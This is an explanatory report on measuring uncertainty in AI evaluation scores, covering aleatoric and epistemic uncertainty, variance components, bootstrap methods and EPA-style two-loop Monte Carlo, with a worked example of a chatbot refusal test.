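# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in AI Evaluation Metrics: Nested Sampling, the Bootstrap and Metric Distributions

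## What varies when an AI system is evaluated

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. The evaluator collects a set of inputs, sends each one to the system, has a person or another program grade the answers, and averages the grades into a score. The score is always somewhat uncertain, and statistics has fairly simple tools for working out how uncertain it is and why. The two main ones are the division of uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, and a resampling method called the bootstrap.

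In a hypothetical evaluation, a chatbot answers 200 harmful requests once each, and a grader marks 188 of the answers as safe, for a score of 94%. With 200 other requests, the same chatbot's score would probably differ because it handles some requests better than others. This spread in expected score across inputs is *input variation*. *Wording variation* is the change in expected score when the evaluator rephrases or reformats the same requests. Even an identical prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time because of *answer noise*, which arises because a chatbot normally draws each next word at random from a set of candidates. *Judge variation* occurs when a second grader, human or model, scores the same answer differently.

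### Three quantities behind one score

Whether any of this counts as error depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to know, which statisticians call the *estimand*. A proper statement of the estimand includes the population of inputs it refers to. Let A(x, e) be the score of one answer, where x is the input and e is the random seed, which represents all the chance involved in generating the answer. A is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Averaging A over seeds gives the expected score of one input, E_e[A], which is the share of safe answers if the chatbot replied to that request over and over. Averaging the expected score over every input in the population gives the mean, μ.

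The evaluator has 200 values of A and wants to know μ, which depends on the population of requests being averaged over. That population might be every harmful request that customers will send next year, every request of a type that some policy forbids, or just the 200 requests in the file. If the evaluator cares only about the file, answer noise is the only source of difference between the score and the estimand.

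The estimand should also specify the wordings and judges. The notation A(x, e) leaves them out, which in effect fixes one wording per request and one judge. Estimating the score across wordings and judges requires varying both and averaging over them. In a *nested design*, each input has its own wordings and each wording has its own answers, as when a writer paraphrases every request by hand. In a *crossed design*, the same wordings or judges apply to every input, as when three judges each mark all 200 answers.

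### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty (engineers often write *aleatory*) is variation inherent in the thing being studied, and it remains however much data is collected. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of wind on a building. The load varies, and keeping more records doesn't change that. But engineers know the pattern of the wind only from a finite record, so their description of the random part is itself uncertain. A longer record improves their estimate of the pattern.

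Someone evaluating a chatbot is in the same position. The chatbot fails on some requests more often than on others, whether the evaluator tests 200 requests or 200,000. Testing more requests does reduce the evaluator's uncertainty about the chatbot's mean performance.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Where a score has two sources of chance, the law of total variance splits its variance exactly:

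Var(A) = Var_x(E_e[A]) + E_x(Var_e[A])

Var_x(E_e[A]) is the variance, across inputs, of each input's expected score, and it is the part due to input variation. E_x(Var_e[A]) is the variance in score among repeated answers to a single input, averaged over all inputs, and it is the part due to answer noise. Each part is a *variance component*, the share of the total variance that comes from one source. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which applies the law to language-model benchmarks, uses the name *data variance* for the first part and *prediction variance* for the second.

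The proof starts by writing a score's deviation from the overall mean as the sum of its deviation from its own input's expected score and that expected score's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all scores gives the two components and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the scores for each input deviate from that input's expected score by zero on average.

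Suppose a population has two equally common requests. The chatbot answers request 1 safely 90% of the time and request 2 safely 50% of the time, so the mean score is 0.7. Each request's expected score is 0.2 from the mean, so the input component of the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. A yes-or-no score with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for request 1 and 0.25 for request 2, so the answer component is their average, 0.17. The total must be 0.21 because a random answer to a random request is itself a yes-or-no score with p = 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

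That check has an awkward consequence. For yes-or-no scores the total depends only on the mean, so very different chatbots share it:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Input component | Answer component | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request safe 70% of the time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half the requests safe 90% of the time, half 50% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 70% of requests always safe, 30% never | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

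An evaluator who has only one answer per request cannot tell these chatbots apart. Separating the two components requires repeated answers to the same inputs, and researchers have measured both this way on public benchmarks.

### Spread and standard error

The claim that input variation is irreducible is consistent with the claim that more questions make an evaluation more precise, because the two claims are about different quantities.

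Take a large population in which half the requests behave like request 1 and half like request 2. The expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and it will be 20 points whether the evaluator samples ten requests or ten thousand. The *standard error* is the standard deviation that the estimated mean would show if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation with fresh samples. That number does shrink. With N inputs and M answers to each,

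Var(estimated mean) = input component / N + answer component / (N × M)

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) has a derivation for a different statistic, and the steps carry over. Averaging M answers divides the answer component by M and leaves the input component alone. Averaging over N independently drawn inputs then divides both by N. For the half-and-half population:

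| Inputs | Answers to each | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

1,000 answers spread over 1,000 inputs give a much better estimate than 1,000 answers spread over 100. With only 100 inputs, no number of repeated answers brings the standard error below 2.0 points. The engineering handbook *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* makes the same distinction in materials testing. A tester can't remove the differences in properties among specimens from the same lot, but can improve an average taken from ten specimens by testing more.

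The standard error also depends on the estimand. If the evaluator wants only the mean over the 100 inputs in the file, the input component drops out of the formula, and the standard error is about 4.1 points with one answer per input and 1.3 points with ten.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent draws, but benchmark questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects for this with a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same group, Miller multiplies the two deviations from the mean. He then sums these products, divides by the squared number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the mean. When questions in a group tend to go well or badly together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

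### Why the labels move

Two different chatbots could have earned the 94% score. Chatbot A gives an unsafe answer to any request 6% of the time, while chatbot B always fails on the same 12 of the 200 requests and never on the others. For an evaluator estimating the mean, the randomness in chatbot A's answers is measurement noise that can be averaged away by sampling more answers, but a user who gets one answer still faces the 6% risk. If the tries are independent, someone who sends chatbot A the same request 20 times has a 71% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, whereas repeating a request to chatbot B doesn't change whether the answer is unsafe.

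Whether a researcher calls variation aleatoric or epistemic depends on the question being studied, and published labels conflict. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, write several paraphrases of a question, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", and sample a model's responses to each. They convert the responses into vectors and split the variance using a multivariate form of the law of total variance. They call variation between paraphrases epistemic, because a model that responded to a question's meaning would respond alike to all its phrasings. Variation among responses to the same paraphrase is aleatoric in their scheme, and they measure a model's prompt sensitivity by the epistemic share of the total. They report that sampling across paraphrases made measured uncertainty a better guide to whether an answer was right, without reducing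 accuracy.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the labels in passing, calling uncertainty from prompting aleatoric and uncertainty from generation epistemic. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), the groups are decoding strategies, the rules for picking words from the model's probabilities. The paper calls differences between strategies epistemic, which is an odd name for the effect of a setting the operator chooses. These differences make up 65% to 72% of the uncertainty of two base models.

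Part of the confusion comes from the decomposition's origins. Cox and colleagues note that it has an established use in Bayesian neural networks, where the groups are different settings of the network's parameters. "Epistemic" suits the variation between those groups because nobody knows the right setting. Later work replaced the parameters with paraphrases or decoding strategies but kept the label. If the groups are test inputs, the between-group term measures variation across inputs, which hardly anyone would call a lack of knowledge. Another source of confusion is that Cox and colleagues study a model's uncertainty about a question, whereas an evaluator is uncertain about a score.

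Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argued in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that classifying uncertainty in engineering models as aleatory or epistemic is a modelling choice. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, at which point the earlier uncertainty turns out to have been epistemic. A National Academies text on earthquake hazard gives a more practical example. Analysts can treat earthquakes near a site as purely random events, or they can model individual faults with unknown positions and stresses. The total uncertainty is about the same, but far more of it is epistemic in the fault model. Treating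 answer noise as aleatory is also a choice. In principle, a program with the model's weights and the seed could compute the answer beforehand, but evaluators treat the seed as chance because they have no use for predicting it.

The argument does not hold for radioactive decay, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives as an example of randomness that physical law makes irreducible. Little of the randomness in a chatbot evaluation is of this kind.

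Some researchers want to replace both terms, as in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). The review *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* illustrates the problem with a learner that knows an event is either certain or impossible, but not which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if the term means how many possibilities remain. The review still recommends keeping the terms and always following them with a definition.

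Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give two good reasons to keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The obvious one is that it identifies which uncertainties further work could reduce. The more important one, in their view, is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence. A LessWrong post on the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying risk from AI corrects an earlier claim that missed such a dependence. The claim was that if an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in one month, the chance over 60 months is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This is right only if each month carries an independent 5% risk. If instead the 5% reflects doubt about the system itself, there might be a 5% chance that it is certain to cause the catastrophe in its first month and a 95% chance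 that it never will. The risk over 60 months would then still be 5%.

The 94% score has a milder version of the problem. If the chatbot later receives a million requests like those in the test and its failure rate is exactly 6%, it will give about 60,000 unsafe answers, give or take about 240 by chance. But the test score has a standard error of 1.7 points, and an error of that size in the estimated failure rate would shift the count by 17,000.

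This report uses *aleatoric* and *epistemic* as defined at the start, relative to a stated estimand. When an evaluator estimates a population mean for a fixed chatbot, input variation, wording variation and answer noise are all aleatoric, and uncertainty about the mean is epistemic. Judge variation comes from the measuring instrument. The report refers to each source by its own name because that is more specific than either label.

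### The bootstrap and the 95% interval

The standard-error formula works for averages. Evaluators also report medians, ratios and fitted curves, which may have no convenient formula. The *bootstrap* handles most of these by resampling the observed data. For the chatbot with 188 safe answers out of 200, it goes like this:

1. List the 200 observed scores, 188 ones and 12 zeros.
2. Draw 200 scores from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
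3. Compute the metric on the drawn scores. It might be 93%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every value.
5. Measure the spread of those values. Their standard deviation estimates the standard error, here about 1.7 points. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles bound a 95% interval, here 90.5% to 97%.

The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population, on the assumption that resamples vary around the sample roughly as real samples would vary around the population. A percentile interval needs more resamples than a standard deviation does. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), on uncertainty in language models, reports standard deviations from 40 resamples, which is enough for a rough estimate, but a 95% percentile interval would have only one value in each 2.5% tail.

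The "95%" means that if many evaluators each drew 200 fresh requests and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the estimand. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*, which can be lower than 95%. For example, if all 200 answers had been safe, every resample would score 100% and the interval would have zero width, even though a chatbot with a true rate of 99% would give 200 safe answers 13% of the time.

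It takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test, to say that this chatbot's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 90.5% and 97%. The interval also does not contain the expected scores of 95% of requests. For chatbot B it contains none of them, because every request scores either 0 or 100%. The interval covers only the variation in what the evaluator resampled. If the evaluator used one wording and one judge, the interval applies only to that wording as graded by that judge, and if the judge is lenient, the interval can be narrow but around the wrong rate.

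Resampling also has to account for the structure of the data. If each input has ten answers, drawing single answers as if they were independent usually makes the interval too narrow. A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole inputs and keeps all of their answers. A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples at several levels, such as task families, then tasks, then attempts. Neither method can make up for having too few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty when clusters are few, and that language-model evaluations often draw on only two to ten sources of problems.

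The 10,000 values from step 4 form a *metric distribution*, a distribution of values for a metric. Readers need to know what varied to produce a metric distribution, because two that look identical on a chart can behave differently as the evaluator collects more data. Resampling the inputs gives a distribution that narrows as the evaluator adds inputs. Scoring the chatbot under a hundred different wordings, with enough inputs to make each score precise, gives a distribution that stays the same width no matter how many wordings the evaluator adds.

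## Environmental risk analysis: simulation in two loops

Analysts who study pollution also had to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. People near a contaminated site face different risks because some of them stay longer or swallow more soil than others. Analysts call these differences *variability*, which is aleatoric. They call their own lack of knowledge, for example about how contaminated the soil is, *uncertainty*, which is epistemic. In the 1990s they began simulating the two in nested loops.

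### From a single number to a distribution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to express the lifetime cancer risk from a site as a single number. An analyst calculated it by putting one value for each input into an equation, often mixing average values with high ones. It was hard to know which people the number applied to. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), a manual for the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, gives a hypothetical example where this method puts a worker's risk at 240 in a million. A simulation then shows that about 99% of such workers would have a lower risk.

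EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus complained about "magic numbers" in 1984 and asked for distributions instead. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) found that the agency had made little progress. The council also recommended distinguishing variability from uncertainty, and the agency gave its analysts the same advice in 1995, according to EPA (2025). In May 1997 EPA issued a policy accepting simulation, provided that analysts could support their data and assumptions.

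These simulations use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws random values for the inputs, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Hoffman and Hammonds (1994) pointed out in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments* that what the computer should draw depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the target is a fixed but unknown value, such as the risk to the average person, one loop is enough. Each draw is a possible set of true values, and the spread of the results expresses the analyst's uncertainty. The analyst needs two loops if the target is itself a distribution known only roughly, such as the spread of risks across a population.

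### The two loops

The procedure, called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo, goes like this:

1. Outer loop: draw one value for each uncertain parameter, such as the mean concentration in the soil.
2. Inner loop: keep those values fixed, draw a few thousand imaginary people, and calculate each person's risk.
3. Sort the risks and plot the share of people at or below each level of risk. This is one cumulative curve.
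4. Go back to step 1 and repeat, several hundred times or more.

Each curve shows one way risk might vary across the population. EPA illustrates this with soil concentrations that follow a normal distribution. The best estimates are a mean of 5 parts per million and a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst is unsure of both. One outer draw gives a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, which makes a gently sloping curve. Another gives 5.4 and 0.3, which makes a steep curve further to the right.

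The computation adds up quickly, since 1,000 outer draws with 5,000 inner draws each require five million values of every input. The parameters in each outer draw also need to be plausible together. In its illustration, EPA draws the mean and the standard deviation independently, and it warns in the guidance that a high mean with a low standard deviation may be unrealistic.

The outer loop needs a distribution for each uncertain parameter, and the bootstrap can supply one. Frey and Rhodes combined two-loop simulation with the bootstrap in 1996, using emissions of toxic air pollutants as their example. In *Quantification of Uncertainty and Variability for Censored Data Sets in Air Toxics*, Frey and Zhao describe the main steps as fitting a distribution to the measured emissions to represent variability, then using a method such as the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its mean and other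 statistics. The analyst can refit the distribution to each resample of the measurements and use each new fit for one pass of the inner loop.

This covers only the error from having a small sample. *Quantification of variability and uncertainty in emission factors* also lists measurement error and unrepresentative data as sources of uncertainty.

### Reading the curves in two directions

Suppose the chart has risk on the horizontal axis and the cumulative share of people on the vertical axis. A horizontal line at 95% crosses each curve at its 95th percentile, and the spread of these crossing points shows the uncertainty about the risk to a highly exposed person. A vertical line at a risk limit crosses each curve at the share of people at or below that limit, so the spread of these points shows the uncertainty about how many people are above it.

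In EPA's example of both readings, the best estimate is that 10% of exposed people have a risk above 1 in a million. Reading vertically, the analyst is 95% sure that no more than 20% of people are above that level. Reading horizontally, the analyst is 95% sure that the risk for the top 10% does not exceed 2 in a million.

The guidance calls these ranges confidence intervals but says it uses the term loosely. The ranges depend on the distributions the analyst chose for the outer loop. For readers who know statistics, the guidance suggests "credible interval" or "probability band" instead.

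### A worked example: swallowing contaminated soil

EPA's guidance works through a hypothetical case with this equation:

Risk = (concentration × soil swallowed per day × days per year × years × cancer potency) / (body weight × averaging time)

The concentration is 500 milligrams per kilogram of soil, body weight is 70 kilograms, the averaging time is 25,550 days (70 years), and the potency is 0.1 per milligram of daily dose per kilogram of body weight. Someone who swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, 250 days a year for nine years, has a risk of about 6 in a million.

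Two inputs vary between people. The number of days per year ranges from 200 to 350, with a peak at 250. The number of years follows a skewed distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 10, cut off at some maximum.

Two other quantities are uncertain. Three equally plausible studies put the soil swallowed by a highly exposed person at 50, 100 and 200 milligrams a day. The longest stay in a survey of the site was 26 years, but data from other populations suggest the maximum could be 40 years. EPA treats all values from 50 to 200 milligrams as equally likely, and likewise all maximums from 26 to 40 years.

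With 250 outer draws and 2,000 inner draws, the simulation produces 250 values for the 95th-percentile risk. Their median is 19 in a million, and the middle 90% lie between 9.1 and 31 in a million. EPA also ran three ordinary simulations, with both uncertain quantities set low, then in the middle, then high, and the 95th-percentile risk ranged from about 7 to 35 in a million. Risk is proportional to the amount of soil swallowed, and the soil studies differ by a factor of four, so they account for most of this fivefold range.

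The example gives only percentiles, but its inputs also determine the share of people above a limit. For a limit of 10 in a million, that share is under 1% with the low values, about 16% with the middle values, and about 44% with the high values.

The two loops also help an analyst decide what to measure next. EPA's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), an appendix to the guidance, has an example in which the mean soil concentration is the largest source of uncertainty about the 95th-percentile risk. Increasing the soil samples from 25 to 50 brings the 90% range for that risk below 10 in a million, assuming the new samples have the same mean and standard deviation as the old.

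### What merging the loops hides

EPA says that it is generally incorrect to merge the two loops into one, although that would be simpler. In a merged simulation, each imaginary person gets a random number of days, a random number of years and a random value for the soil swallowed. With the inputs above, this would put about 23% of people above a risk of 10 in a million. That figure is an average over outer draws in which the share ranges from under 1% to about 44%, and the merged curve does not show that range.

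Two imaginary towns illustrate the problem. In the first, analysts know that 10% of residents drink from a contaminated well and have a cancer risk of 100 in a million, while the other residents have no risk. In the second, everyone drinks from the same well, and there is a 10% chance that it is contaminated, which would give every resident a risk of 100 in a million. A merged simulation gives both towns the same curve, with 10% of the draws at 100 in a million and the rest at zero. The expected number of cancers per resident is also the same.

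With two loops, every outer draw for the first town gives the same curve, in which 10% of people are at high risk. For the second town, nine in ten curves have nobody at risk and one in ten has everybody at risk. So the first town should find the affected households, while the second should test its well.

### Bounds instead of distributions

EPA turned three studies of soil ingestion into a uniform distribution. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) objected to this kind of step. They agreed that analysts should treat variability and ignorance separately, but argued that second-order Monte Carlo often requires assumptions that nobody can justify. In their view, analysts who know only that a number lies in some range should calculate with the range.

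Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents said that it lies between 0.06 and 0.2, the product of the two minimums and the product of the two maximums. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, and most of their solutions gave each number a uniform distribution. That makes products near the middle of the range more likely than products near the ends, although nothing in the problem supports this.

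When one input is known only as a range and the other varies, the result is a *probability box*, a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every curve consistent with the evidence. In another of Ferson's examples, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, B varies with a median of 5, and the aim is to find how often their product is below 1. If A is 0.2, this happens whenever B is below 5, which is half the time. If A is 0.3, B has to be below 3.3, which happens about 2% of the time. Those two values of A give the edges of the box, so at 1 the box stretches from 2% to 50%. Monte Carlo with a uniform distribution for A gives a probability of 15%.

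A probability box assigns no probabilities to the curves between its edges. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways of building one from data or theory. In EPA's soil example, risk rises with both uncertain quantities, so the low and high runs are the edges of a probability box, and the 95th-percentile risk lies between about 7 and 35 in a million.

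Ferson applies the same reasoning to dependence between inputs. In a third example, two inputs have known distributions, and in a Monte Carlo simulation that assumes they are independent, their product exceeds 14 about 6.5% of the time. If nothing is known about how the inputs depend on each other, the true frequency could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

EPA gives practical reasons for using distributions. With separate low and high runs, an analyst gets several estimates of the high-end risk but cannot tell how confident to be that the risk is below a limit. A two-loop simulation quantifies that confidence and handles many uncertain inputs at once.

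Ferson also rejects a philosophical reply from subjectivists, who hold that probability measures a person's degree of belief, so a uniform distribution can legitimately state what an analyst believes about a number. Some subjectivists even consider it misguided to separate variability from ignorance, which would eliminate the two loops. Ferson answers that a public health assessment should estimate how often harm occurs, and that one analyst's beliefs have no place in it.

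EPA's own numbers partly support Ferson. Suppose the limit for the 95th-percentile risk is 20 in a million. With the uniform distribution, the chance of being below the limit is slightly better than even, since the median is 19. If the analyst instead gives each of the three soil studies a one-third chance of being right, the chance is two-thirds, because only the highest value puts the risk above the limit. The studies give no reason to prefer either distribution. If the limit were 40 in a million, the box alone would be enough for a decision. At 20 it isn't, and the decision-maker needs a better study or someone's judgement. A bootstrap is less open to this objection because its spread comes from data, although it still assumes that the sample resembles the population.

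### From people to test inputs

The parts of the procedure carry over to an AI evaluation:

| Contaminated site | AI evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Exposed person | Test input |
| A person's risk | An input's expected failure rate |
| Variability between people | Input variation |
| Uncertain parameters | What a finite test leaves unknown about the failure rates |
| One cumulative curve | One possible spread of failure rates across the population of inputs |
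| 95th-percentile risk | The failure rate that only 5% of inputs exceed |
| Share of people above a risk limit | Share of inputs that fail more often than some limit |

An evaluator who wants only the mean score is in Hoffman and Hammonds's first situation, where the target is fixed but unknown, and an ordinary bootstrap is enough. The second loop is for questions about how failure rates vary across requests, such as what share of requests fail more than half the time. Of the two chatbots that could have scored 94%, chatbot A fails 6% of the time on every request, so its curve is a single step at 6% and no requests fail more than half the time. Chatbot B's failures all occur on the same few requests, so 6% of requests do.

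EPA's analysts calculate each imaginary person's risk from an equation, but an evaluator has to estimate each request's failure rate from a few answers. Chatbot A has the same failure rate on every request, yet with ten answers to each, it would show no failures on about 54% of requests and two or more on about 12%. A curve drawn directly from the observed rates would show this answer noise as input variation, so the evaluator has to remove the noise first.

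Bootstrapping the test requests can then supply the outer loop, but only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of them. It gives no information about kinds of requests the evaluator never collected. If those might make up 10% of real use, and nothing is known about how the chatbot handles them, Ferson's approach would let their failure rate be anything from 0 to 100%. This would widen the range for the overall failure rate by as much as ten percentage points.

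## A worked example: a refusal test with several wordings and answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to harmful requests. The evaluator draws 200 requests at random from a large collection, has a writer phrase each one in 5 ways, and sends each phrasing to the chatbot 4 times. A judge grades the 4,000 answers and marks 240 of them, or 6%, as unsafe.

The estimand is the chatbot's mean failure rate, as graded by this one judge, over every request in the collection, every wording the writer might have produced and every answer the chatbot might have given. The design is nested because the third wording of one request does not correspond to the third wording of another.

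### The three components

A score is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so the variance of a single score is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Applying the law of total variance twice splits it into three components:

| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 0.0140 | 11.8 |
| Wordings of the same request | 0.0060 | 7.7 |
| Answers to the same wording | 0.0364 | 19.1 |

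An evaluator can estimate these components from the bottom up, starting with the answers. The four answers to one wording differ only because of answer noise, so their sample variance, averaged over all 1,000 wordings, estimates the answer component directly. The five wording averages for a request differ partly because of the wordings and partly because each average still contains some answer noise, so the evaluator has to subtract that noise's contribution from their variance. The variance of the 200 request averages needs the same kind of correction.

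| Sample variance of | Expected value | Noise to subtract | Component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 answers to a wording | 0.0364 | none | 0.0364 |
| 5 wording averages for a request | 0.0151 | 0.0364 / 4 = 0.0091 | 0.0060 |
| 200 request averages | 0.0170 | 0.0151 / 5 = 0.0030 | 0.0140 |

In a real test, the sample variances would differ from their expected values, and the estimate of a small variance component could be negative. The rest of the example uses the true values.

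### The standard error

Each score is the sum of the overall mean μ and three deviations: how far the request's expected score is from μ, how far the wording's expected score is from the request's, and how far the actual answer is from the wording's expected score. These deviations are uncorrelated, so the variances of their averages add up. The 4,000 scores contain 4,000 separate answer deviations, but only 1,000 wording deviations and 200 request deviations. Therefore

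Var(mean) = 0.0140/200 + 0.0060/1000 + 0.0364/4000

= 0.0000700 + 0.0000060 + 0.0000091 = 0.0000851

The square root gives a standard error of 0.92 percentage points. For N requests, J wordings of each and M answers to each wording, the formula is

Var(mean) = requests/N + wordings/(N × J) + answers/(N × J × M)

where each name stands for that variance component. Differences between requests make up only a quarter of the variance of a single score, but 82% of the variance of the mean, because the test has so few requests compared with answers.

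An evaluator who treats all 4,000 answers as independent would take the square root of 0.0564/4000 and report a standard error of 0.38 points. The correct standard error is about 2.5 times as large, so a nominal 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true mean less than 60% of the time. The gap can be wider on real benchmarks. Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, as cited by Chandrahas (2026) in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models.

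Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two variances the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses it to convert a clustered sample into an equivalent number of independent observations. The design effect here is about 6, so the 4,000 answers give the same precision as about 660 independent ones.

Another evaluator might rerun the same 1,000 prompts several times and report how much the score varies. This measures only the answer term and gives a standard error of 0.30 points, which is correct only if the estimand is the failure rate on these 1,000 prompts.

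### Spending the budget

Unlimited wordings and answers for the same 200 requests would reduce the standard error only from 0.92 to 0.84 points, a drop of less than 10%. Doubling the number of requests, with the same 5 wordings and 4 answers each, would reduce it to 0.65.

| Requests | Wordings of each | Answers to each wording | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
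| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 1.68 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 5 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 10 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 5 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.38 |

The design with 400 requests and one answer per wording uses half as many answers as the original and still gives a smaller standard error. The last row shows that 0.38 would be the right standard error only if the evaluator had used 4,000 different requests.

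Going from one answer per request to twenty almost halves the standard error, from 1.68 points to 0.92. Engineers at the jobs website Indeed derived that, however many times the evaluator runs each input, the standard error can't fall below its single-run value times the square root of the share of variance that lies between inputs. That share is about 25% in the refusal test, so repetition can at most halve the standard error. The engineers suggest starting with three or five runs per input.

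Repetition is worth more when requests cost more than answers, for example because an expert has to write them. Suppose that each answer uses a fresh wording and that wordings are free. The number of answers per request that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is then

√(cost of a request / cost of an answer × 0.0424 / 0.0140)

where 0.0424 is the sum of the wording and answer components. If a request costs as much as an answer, the best number is one or two. If it costs 100 times as much, the best number is about 17. The drawback of using each wording only once is that the evaluator can't tell wording variation from answer noise, which takes at least two answers to some of the wordings.

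### Resampling the test

A cluster bootstrap gives the same standard error without any formula:

1. List the 200 requests, each with its 20 scores.
2. Draw 200 requests from the list at random, with replacement. Each time a request comes up, take all 20 of its scores.
3. Average the 4,000 scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and get the standard error and the 95% interval from the averages as in an ordinary bootstrap.

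The standard error should be about 0.92 points and the interval roughly 4.2% to 7.8%.

Step 2 does not need to resample wordings or answers, because the 200 request averages already differ for all three reasons. That is why their variance is 0.0170 rather than 0.0140. Dividing 0.0170 by 200 gives 0.0000851, the same as the formula.

A hierarchical bootstrap changes step 2. After drawing a request, the evaluator draws 5 of its wordings with replacement, then 4 answers with replacement from each wording drawn. This inflates the standard error to about 1.02 points, because the extra resampling adds noise to averages that already contain noise of the same kind.

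Drawing requests contributes the full 0.0000851. Drawing wordings adds the variance among the observed wording averages, which includes both wording variation and answer noise, and drawing answers adds answer noise yet again. Resampling five things captures only four-fifths of their variance on average, and resampling four things captures three-quarters. Altogether the procedure counts the wording term 1.8 times and the answer term 1 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 2.55 times:

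0.0000700 + 1.8 × 0.0000060 + 2.55 × 0.0000091 = 0.0001040

The intervals are about 11% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of about 97%.

### Which version covers well

Engineers at Indeed compared the two methods by simulating a model with a true accuracy of 70%, tested on 200 inputs with five runs of each. Over 2,000 simulated tests, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals contained it 98.9% of the time and were 31% wider, as the counting argument above predicts. The extra width is greater than in the refusal test because about 97% of the variance in the simulation is noise between runs on the same input, which the hierarchical bootstrap overcounts.

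They also tried replacing the five answers to each input with the most common one, as an evaluator might to tidy the data. The resulting intervals had zero coverage because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer, so they were around the wrong quantity. In the refusal test, counting a request as failed only when most of its answers are unsafe could easily reduce the measured failure rate from 6% to below 2%.

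Anglin reached a different conclusion for some designs. She simulated 5 to 50 people, each with a rate of correct classification drawn from a distribution with a mean of 90%. With about 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% and the hierarchical bootstrap's was higher than necessary. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. For all these figures, Anglin added an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text, to correct for small samples with rates near 0 or 100%. Without this correction, the cluster bootstrap did worse.

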